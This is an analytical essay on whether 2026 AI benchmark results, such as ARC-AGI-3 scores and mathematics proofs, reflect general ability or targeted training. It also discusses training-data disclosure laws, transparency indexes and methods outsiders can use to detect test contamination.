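A company choosing examples for a product launch will choose successes, so readers can learn little from the list about how often the model fails. Black-hole physics is also highly mathematical, so success there is limited evidence of ability outside mathematics. The electronic devices are better evidence, because testing a physical device is slower and more expensive than checking a proof, although a developer could have used circuit simulators to train the model.

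Even so, the list makes Marcus's comparison with Deep Blue hard to defend. IBM's Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Anthropic sells one model that proves theorems, writes software and designs circuits. "No generality whatsoever" is an implausible description of such a model, but Marcus was describing an internal OpenAI system that outsiders couldn't try, and that system could in principle have been much narrower than the company's products.

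Models with this kind of breadth can still have surprising weaknesses. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models as "jagged", meaning that they perform like experts on many difficult tasks but fail others that most people find simple. Difficulty is a decent guide to what a person can do. Someone who can prove a deep theorem can almost certainly learn a simple puzzle game, but for a while in 2026 this was not true of AI.

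### From below 1 percent to 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is a set of 135 small puzzle games. Unlike the grid puzzles that OpenAI's o3 faced in 2024, the games are interactive and come with no instructions. A player has to experiment, work out the rules and the goal, and carry what it learns from one level to the next. At least two people without special training have solved every game.

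The spring's leading models failed almost completely, scoring 0.43 percent (GPT-5.5) and 0.18 percent (Claude Opus 4.7) according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of play and found that the models often identified what a button did but not what it was for. They also kept mistaking the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong, and wasted moves as a result. Marcus's theory would predict this, because the models were relying on similarity to their training data where they needed to find a new rule.

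By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about covering every link in a network exactly twice with loops, but it scored badly on games that ordinary people can learn. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI blamed the test conditions. The model did much better when the software preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. With these settings, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

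ARC Prize has since reported scores under both conditions. Its standard harness (the software that connects a model to the game) lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. A "provider adapter" also preserves reasoning that outsiders can't see. The December figures below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the GPT-6 Astra figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

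| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| By October | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6 Astra scored 62 points higher than GPT-5.5 on the standard harness, so the adapter can't explain the whole improvement. At its maximum reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 98.6 percent with the adapter. Differences in training don't explain the gap between the two columns, because both scores in each row come from the same model. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same interface, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, who don't forget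 their reasoning after every move.

GPT-6 Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games.

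Astra's notes help explain how it did this. It invented a compact notation for each game to record objects, coordinates and rules, and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In the spring, models had called an unfamiliar game Breakout and played it as if it were. Astra instead planned from the rules it had recorded for each game, which is hard to describe as recalling a stored solution.

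ARC Prize called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but did not call Astra AGI, and pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The games are therefore another verifiable domain, and a developer could write thousands of similar ones, let a model practise on them and reward it for each completed level. ARC Prize's report doesn't describe Astra's training, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of this practice it had. Such practice could teach a model how to explore a private game, though it wouldn't reveal the game's rules.

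Independent competitors have shown how much effort aimed at the test can achieve. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open Qwen model that scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. It ran on one graphics processor without internet access. Frieder trained no weights on the test games. The agents learned during play by testing guesses with short runs of actions and keeping files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts.

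This is evidence for generality, because a language model not built for these games could learn them by taking notes. But Frieder also did a lot of specialized engineering, and one of the versions entered used weights trained by reinforcement learning. The title reflects the finding that the score came from many design and training choices together. The system had some of its general ability in the model and some of its test-specific ability in the surrounding software.

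Narrow preparation alone could produce a good score on the previous test, ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard. A model that small is clearly not a general intelligence, so a good score on puzzles that look new needs the same caution as a good score in mathematics.

According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team thinks the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs drew on the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, namely finding goals, planning, memory and exploration. The resemblance is plausible for planning and memory but weaker for finding goals, because ARC-AGI-3's games don't state their goals, whereas OpenAI told its agents which theorem to prove. ARC Prize's next test, which it hopes to launch in early 2027, will focus on inventing new ideas.

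### Tasks that are hard to score

A better test of the narrow reading would use work that neither a game nor a proof checker can score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, included some work of this kind in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

METR estimates the "time horizon" of AI models on tasks with checkable answers. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and METR estimates that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Most of these tasks involve software, so the models' rapid progress isn't limited to mathematics.

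The models were weaker at work that called for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

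The first result is especially relevant to the proofs because designing a useful test takes a sense of what is worth finding out, as well as the technical knowledge these models have in abundance. A model working on a famous theorem doesn't need that sense, because mathematicians decided long ago that the theorem mattered. How bad the result is depends partly on how often the same judges would approve a human expert's proposal, since most people's first ideas for a test aren't much good either.

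Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI, told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him. Ten days earlier, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan had described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research.

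Open-ended work can keep improving while the gap grows, and Kinniment and colleagues found progress on the hard-to-score tasks too. If models learned only how to satisfy a checker, they shouldn't improve on these tasks unless developers also trained them separately on judgment, with human graders or other models doing the scoring. Developers do some of this training, so it could explain the progress, and so could general ability. The progress is still some evidence against the claim that there is no generality at all.

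Benchmark scores can also make AI progress look more general than it is, because most benchmarks are built from questions with definite answers. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on several measures at about the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. But it warned that programming and mathematics are natural targets for reinforcement learning, and that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

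Everyday work falls between a theorem and a philosophical argument. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and its GDPval benchmark has professionals judge the kinds of documents and plans people produce at work. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), OpenAI highlighted Astra's 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 but reported no GDPval result for it. That doesn't mean Astra did badly on GDPval, but a score would have been more useful than another mathematics result for deciding between Marcus's two possibilities.

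### What if every field had its own training data?

Developers can point to one model that does well in mathematics, programming, physics and puzzle games. Marcus can reply that the developer may have prepared the model for each separately. The model would then be a collection of narrow skills, and its success in these fields would be weak evidence of ability in others.

The reply is logically sound, and its strength depends on how much a developer could have prepared. Suppose a narrow system succeeds only in fields that its developer prepared it for, and the chance that the developer covered any particular field is q. If the fields are independent, the chance that it succeeds in k of them is q^k:

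| Chance that the developer covered a field | Chance of success in all 10 fields |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

Ten successes in a row are strong evidence of a more general ability if developers prepare for about half of all fields, but almost worthless as evidence if they prepare for nearly everything that people test. Companies have strong reasons to train on whatever customers and benchmark makers care about, so they have probably prepared for most well-known fields. They should be much less likely to have prepared for a game that somebody invented last month and kept private, unless practice on similar games counts as preparation. Companies also choose which successes to announce, which makes it easier to produce an impressive list.

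Marcus has long claimed that networks tend to break down outside their training distribution, and he restated the claim in Communications of the ACM. It is testable only if somebody can say where that distribution ends. Otherwise, a critic may use the result to decide whether the training data included similar tasks. If a model fails, the task was outside its training data, and if it succeeds, the developer must have trained it on something similar. No result could then count against the claim. While companies keep their training data secret, Marcus can't use it to find where the distribution ends, so he would have to name in advance the tasks that he considers outside the distribution.

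ARC-AGI-3 came close to being such a case. ARC Prize designed the games to be unfamiliar, and the models' failures in the spring fitted Marcus's theory well. If those failures were evidence for the theory, the later successes must be evidence against it, even though hidden practice might explain part of the improvement. OpenAI made a riskier claim in July, that the test software was holding its model back. Anyone with access to the model could check this by trying both settings, and ARC Prize's later results under both largely supported it.

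Marcus's argument has a problem when he treats a success as narrow without saying what a broad system would have done differently. His October wording avoids this problem because he said only that the system might be narrow.

Whether a model has one general ability or a thousand trained ones matters a great deal for forecasts, though it may not matter to someone who wants a theorem proved or a program written. If every field needs its own practice problems and reliable grading, AI will advance quickly where both are easy to produce and slowly elsewhere, and Kruer's point about the effort needed to specify a task becomes a serious obstacle. If ability carries over between fields, models should keep getting better at work that nobody can score automatically, without separate training for each kind.

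## What would disclosure settle, and what can outsiders test without it?

Suppose an evaluator thinks a new model is as likely to be broadly capable as to be good only at what its developer prepared it for. The model then gets a high score on a well-known benchmark. If a broadly capable model and a narrow one that had practised on similar problems would each have a 0.8 probability of scoring that high, the odds formula multiplies the starting odds by 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, and the evaluator stays at even odds.

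On a fresh test of a different kind, a narrow model might have only a 0.2 chance of a high score, compared with 0.8 for a broadly capable model. A high score would then multiply the odds that the model is broadly capable by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, raising the probability from 50 to 80 percent. A low score would divide the odds by 4, lowering the probability from 50 to 20 percent.

Often the evaluator can't tell which of these situations applies, because the test looks new but the developer may have prepared for it anyway. Let t be the chance that it did. A narrow model's chance of a high score is then 0.8t + 0.2(1 − t), and the score multiplies the odds by

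0.8 / (0.2 + 0.6t)

| Chance that the developer prepared for the test (t) | Odds of broad ability after a high score | Probability of broad ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 10% | 3.1 to 1 | 75% |
| 50% | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 90% | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Disclosure would replace a guess about t with a value close to 0 or 100 percent. An evaluator in the middle row would move from 62 percent to either 80 or 50. This supports Marcus's complaint that secrecy makes a success less informative. But secrecy makes a success nearly useless as evidence only when t is close to 100 percent, which is plausible for a famous benchmark but not for most new tests.

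### What would an evaluator want to know?

Five disclosures would help, and each would answer a different charge.

| Disclosure | Charge it would answer | Case where it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of the data, and its latest date | The model had already seen the solution, or someone's private work towards it | Navier–Stokes |
| A check for overlap between the training data and the test | Leaked problems raised the score | Qwen2.5 on MATH-500 |
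| Any synthetic data made for this kind of task | The developer drilled the model on close variants of the test | o3 on FrontierMath |
| The score without the targeted training | Practice on the test's public examples explains the result | o3 on ARC-AGI |
| The number of problems and attempts | The company announced its successes and kept quiet about its failures | The unit distance conjecture |

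To report an overlap check, the developer need only give c, m and a from the leakage formula. For example, it might report that 4 percent of the test problems appeared in the training data, and that the model got 91 percent of those right and 88 percent of the others. If the two groups were equally hard, the leak would have added 0.04 × 3 = 0.12 percentage points to the score, leaving little to dispute.

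The score without the targeted training is probably the most useful thing to disclose, because with only a description of the data, outsiders would still have to guess how much that training helped. Publishing the scores with and without it would also reveal little, since the company wouldn't have to release any data. But retraining a model to get the second score can be expensive. OpenAI could have repeated just the stage of o3's training that included the 300 ARC puzzles, leaving them out. If the relevant material is spread through pretraining, though, a clean comparison requires retraining the whole model, which a developer would probably do only with small models.

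Even full disclosure wouldn't end every dispute. If OpenAI revealed that it had trained its October model on ten million research-level theorems, Marcus could call the model a mathematics specialist, while Noam Brown could call it a general reasoner with extensive training in mathematics. They would need tests outside mathematics to settle the disagreement.

### Why do developers keep their data private?

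The reason companies give most openly for withholding training data is competition. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law (1)* (2025). Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that xAI later told an appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

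Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) write in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that copyright lawsuits also discourage developers from being open about training data, and note that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. In the same month that xAI sued, OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, told California lawmakers that they shouldn't require developers to tell copyright holders whether a training set includes their works. According to Wu (2025), in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus*, Gray said that AI companies were increasingly working with copyright holders.

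Privacy is a good reason not to publish the data itself. OpenAI acknowledges that its datasets may include personal information, and some of it comes from users' conversations. The risk of misuse is a weaker reason here. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google have cited security when withholding some kinds of information, but it is hard to see how knowing the number of synthetic geometry problems a model was trained on would help an attacker.

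According to Popular AI, California's lawyers argue that a general description is enough to comply, and that xAI has yet to name any trade secret the law would expose. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026, criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law (1)* (2026). CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a campaign page supporting the law, objects that xAI is claiming trade secret protection for material it obtained from other people. A brief described in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large technology companies control access to information about their systems that people need to make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

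In the 2025 transparency index, IBM received full marks for disclosing its training data, so other companies' secrecy is at least partly a choice. However, IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and a company that has spent far more on a leading model has more to lose from disclosure.

Most of these arguments concern lists of sources and hardly apply to an overlap check, a score without the targeted training or a count of attempts. Disclosing that 4 percent of the test problems had leaked, for example, wouldn't let a rival build a dataset or a novelist find out whether the model was trained on a particular book. The competitive argument is strongest for synthetic data, because a good description of how a company generates its practice problems could show rivals how to copy them. Even then, the company could say whether it had aimed the problems at a particular test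 without explaining how it made them.

### What do the EU and California require?

The European Union's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, using a standard template. This requirement took effect for new models in August 2025. Under the Act as adopted, the European Commission could enforce it from August 2, 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated three days earlier.

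OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) partly answers Marcus's question about augmentation by showing that it was part of that model's training. OpenAI used specialized internal and outside models to generate synthetic data "for targeted training objectives", including in domains where specialized training data is scarce. It lists reasoning and coding among the possible uses and names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data. OpenAI doesn't mention mathematics there, give the amount of synthetic data or say whether any of it resembled a benchmark.

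The rest is similarly broad. The template has three size bands for text, and OpenAI ticked the top one, "more than 10 trillion tokens". It names only one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The company also confirms that Astra's training may have included individuals' ChatGPT and Codex sessions, but that doesn't show what the Navier–Stokes model was trained on.

The most useful detail may be the latest date of data collection. In the template's field for that date, OpenAI wrote that "some data" was collected no later than August 6, 2026. The wording is clumsy because it leaves open when the rest was collected. But if August 6 was the cut-off, ARC-AGI-3 had already been public for more than four months, so OpenAI would have had time to make similar practice games, though that doesn't show that it made any.

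California's law, AB 2013, has applied since January 1, 2026. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* lists twelve topics that a developer's summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size and when the developer collected them. A developer must state whether it used synthetic data but does not have to explain why.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs. Its only sentence on synthetic data says that OpenAI uses it. The summary says that OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018, whereas the EU summary says the crawled data for Astra goes back to about March 2013. Both could be true if the older pages came from someone else's archive, but neither document explains the difference.

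PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that Anthropic's first filing was similarly general. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to base their summaries on these two, so brief summaries may become normal.

AB 2013 was still in force at the end of November 2026. According to Popular AI, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's request to temporarily block the law on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28. One of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information would end. The law sets no penalties, but the state could probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law.

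Neither set of rules comes close to the evaluator's list:

| Disclosure | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and dates | Broad categories, names of large public datasets, latest collection date | High-level summary and collection period |
| Overlap with tests | Not required | Not required |
| Synthetic data made for the task | Whether the developer used synthetic data, and which models made it | Whether the developer used any; purpose optional |
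| Score without targeted training | Not required | Not required |
| Problems and attempts | Not required | Not required |

This is understandable, since lawmakers were mainly thinking of consumers and copyright holders, such as an author who wants to know whether a model was trained on a book. Someone evaluating a mathematics result wants to know how closely the training data resembled the test.

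The rules also don't cover the models at the center of the argument in 2026. California's applies when a developer makes a system publicly available, and Europe's when it places a model on the market. OpenAI used unreleased internal models for the unit distance disproof, the Navier–Stokes proof and the October results. It says it is working towards releasing the October model, and if it does, it will have to publish a summary. If that summary resembles Astra's, Marcus will learn that the model was trained on synthetic data, but very little about what that data contained.

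### The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about openness since 2023. In the 2025 edition, published that December, Wan and colleagues gave 13 companies an average of 41 points, down from 58 in 2024, partly because the questions were stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent the year before.

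Twelve of the questions are about how a company acquired its data, and another five are about the data's properties, such as its size and the subjects it covers.

| Company and model | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 17% | 20% |
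| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 companies | 31% | 15% |

The OpenAI row is for o3, the model Marcus had asked about. OpenAI earned its one point on data acquisition by naming its web crawler and explaining how site owners can block it. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists as "Not disclosed" the source and purpose of o3's synthetic data, the total amount of training data, and whether any outsider had access to it. Marcus's questions about augmentation had gone largely unanswered, apart from Nat McAleese's statement that o3's training had not targeted FrontierMath.

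One of the questions on capabilities, which is very close to Marcus's, is which abilities the developer specifically trained for in post-training. Seven companies answered it adequately, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them.

No company received the point for measuring and disclosing the overlap between its training data and its tests, not even IBM, which answered every question about the data itself. So secrecy about sources can't be the only reason for the omission. Companies may see little benefit in publishing a number that could only make their scores look worse.

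These scores describe models from early 2025 and predate both sets of disclosures. OpenAI's summary for Astra names models that made its synthetic data and gives a general purpose for that data. OpenAI disclosed neither for o3. The European rule has therefore produced some new information, though far less than Marcus wants.

### Can outsiders detect leaked text?

Someone with access to both the test and the training data can search them for shared runs of words, called n-grams. Some benchmark files also contain a canary string, a random sequence that appears nowhere else. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove the files that contain it. A model that can reproduce the string has almost certainly trained on those files.

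Both methods are weak against rewording. In the example about James's letters, the original and the reworded problem have the same numbers and the same answer, but they share no run of more than three words, so a search for runs of eight words would miss the copy. A canary also fails if someone pastes the problems into a web forum without it.

Outsiders can search Common Crawl, a public web archive, but not OpenAI's training data. If a test problem appears in the archive, it was available to the company before training. The problem may still not have reached the model, because OpenAI filters the archive before using it.

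Membership inference tries to tell from a model's behavior whether a particular text was in its training data. A language model gives each successive token a probability, and its average surprise at a text of n tokens is

L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

Models usually assign higher probability to text they have trained on than to similar text they haven't. But they also assign high probability to simple or conventional writing, so a tester needs to compare the text with equally simple and conventional text that the model hasn't trained on. Zhang and colleagues faced this problem when they used the probability that models assigned to GSM8K as a sign of memorization.

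Testers can get around this by using the order of the problems. If a benchmark's order is arbitrary and a model has never seen the file, the model should predict the published order no better than any other. A tester can measure L for the published order and for 99 random shuffles. If the model hasn't seen the file, the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of being the least surprising of the hundred. If it is the least surprising, leakage is a much better explanation than luck. The test would miss leakage if the developer had shuffled or reworded the problems before training.

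The tester also needs the probabilities that the model assigns to a supplied text, which companies often don't provide for closed models. Recitation tests like the ones on Qwen2.5 and ERNIE need only the model's output, but they miss anything the model has learned but can't repeat. A text that appeared once among trillions of tokens may leave too faint a trace for any of these methods to detect.

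An open problem usually has no published solution to look for, but in the Navier–Stokes case, Buckmaster and Alpöge have their own drafts. If OpenAI released the model and provided its word probabilities, they could test whether it assigns unusually high probabilities to those drafts. They would have to use passages that never appeared in their published papers, because OpenAI may have trained a later version of the model on those papers.

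### Changing the problems or the date

Testers can alter the problems instead of searching for leaked text. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, describes SciEval, a science benchmark that includes newly generated questions. GPT-4 correctly answered 65 percent of the fixed physics questions and 26 percent of the generated ones. Fodor attributes the drop to contamination, though the generated questions may also have been harder.

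Fodor thinks even generated questions are insufficient, because a model can learn their form and structure as well as their numbers. New problems written to match an old test, such as Scale AI's GSM1k, have the same weakness. A large drop in a model's score on altered problems is evidence of leakage if the difficulty is the same. If the score doesn't drop, that shows only that the model can handle that type of problem, whether through general ability or practice.

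A model's scores on unrelated tests can help distinguish the two. Fodor cites an experiment in which researchers trained several models on the practice sections of question-answering and reading benchmarks. Performance doubled, but training on some benchmarks made the models worse at others. Similarly, coaching people for an intelligence test raises their scores but makes those scores poorer predictors of how they will do on other tasks. If a model improves sharply on one benchmark and hardly at all on others that should need the same ability, targeted training is a likely reason. This method works less well when the developer has trained the model for all the popular benchmarks.

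Held-out problems protect against copying if they stay secret. Epoch AI withholds some FrontierMath solutions from OpenAI for this reason, and First Proof uses problems whose solutions nobody has published. Neither can rule out that a model was trained on similar material.

Another method is to test a model on problems written after its training data ends. The easiest way is to download an open model before the problems exist. The developer can't later train that copy on them, as it could with a model on its own servers. The tester must still prevent the model from looking up answers online.

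A more ambitious version would be to train a model only on texts from before a discovery and see whether it could make the discovery. For example, a developer could end the training data at April 2026 and give the model the unit distance conjecture. If the model disproved it, no later discussion of the solution could have helped. The developer could repeat the test with many other theorems to get a success rate, which would be much more informative than one famous success because the list of theorems could be fixed before training.

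It is hard to keep later knowledge out of the training data. Some web pages have the wrong date, people edit old articles, and synthetic data can include later knowledge from a newer model. Since OpenAI used GPT-5.6 to make some of Astra's practice material, a version of Astra with an early cut-off would need new synthetic data from an older model. Training at this scale is also too expensive for most outsiders. They could do the experiment with a small model, but its failure to find a proof would be weak evidence about what a leading model could do.

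None of these dated tests rules out targeted practice, because a model whose data ends in April 2026 could still have been trained for months on synthetic problems in combinatorial geometry.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An outsider with access to a company's records could check its claims without making the data public. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members employee-like access. The following month, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI systems.

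It is unclear whether either company's agreements cover training data. Employee-like access at Anthropic might include it, but companies often restrict sensitive data even among employees. At OpenAI, each organization works within an agreed scope, so access to one set of records doesn't imply access to another.

The evaluators' usual work also has little to do with Marcus's question. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long-running autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. Evaluators doing this work want to know what a model might do and how dangerous it could be, so they have less reason to ask how many practice problems its mathematical ability came from.

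Still, embedded evaluators could provide several items on the list. They could run an overlap search and publish only the number of matches, or confirm the date after which no user data entered a model. They could also count the problems the company tried before it announced a success. This would avoid most objections about competition and privacy.

The companies would keep some control over what the public learned. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. If a company treats even the existence of a practice set as confidential, an evaluator might know the answer to Marcus's question but be unable to publish it. A useful agreement would state in advance what evaluators may report about the model's training, including how many of a test's problems were in the training data and whether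 the company made practice material for that test.
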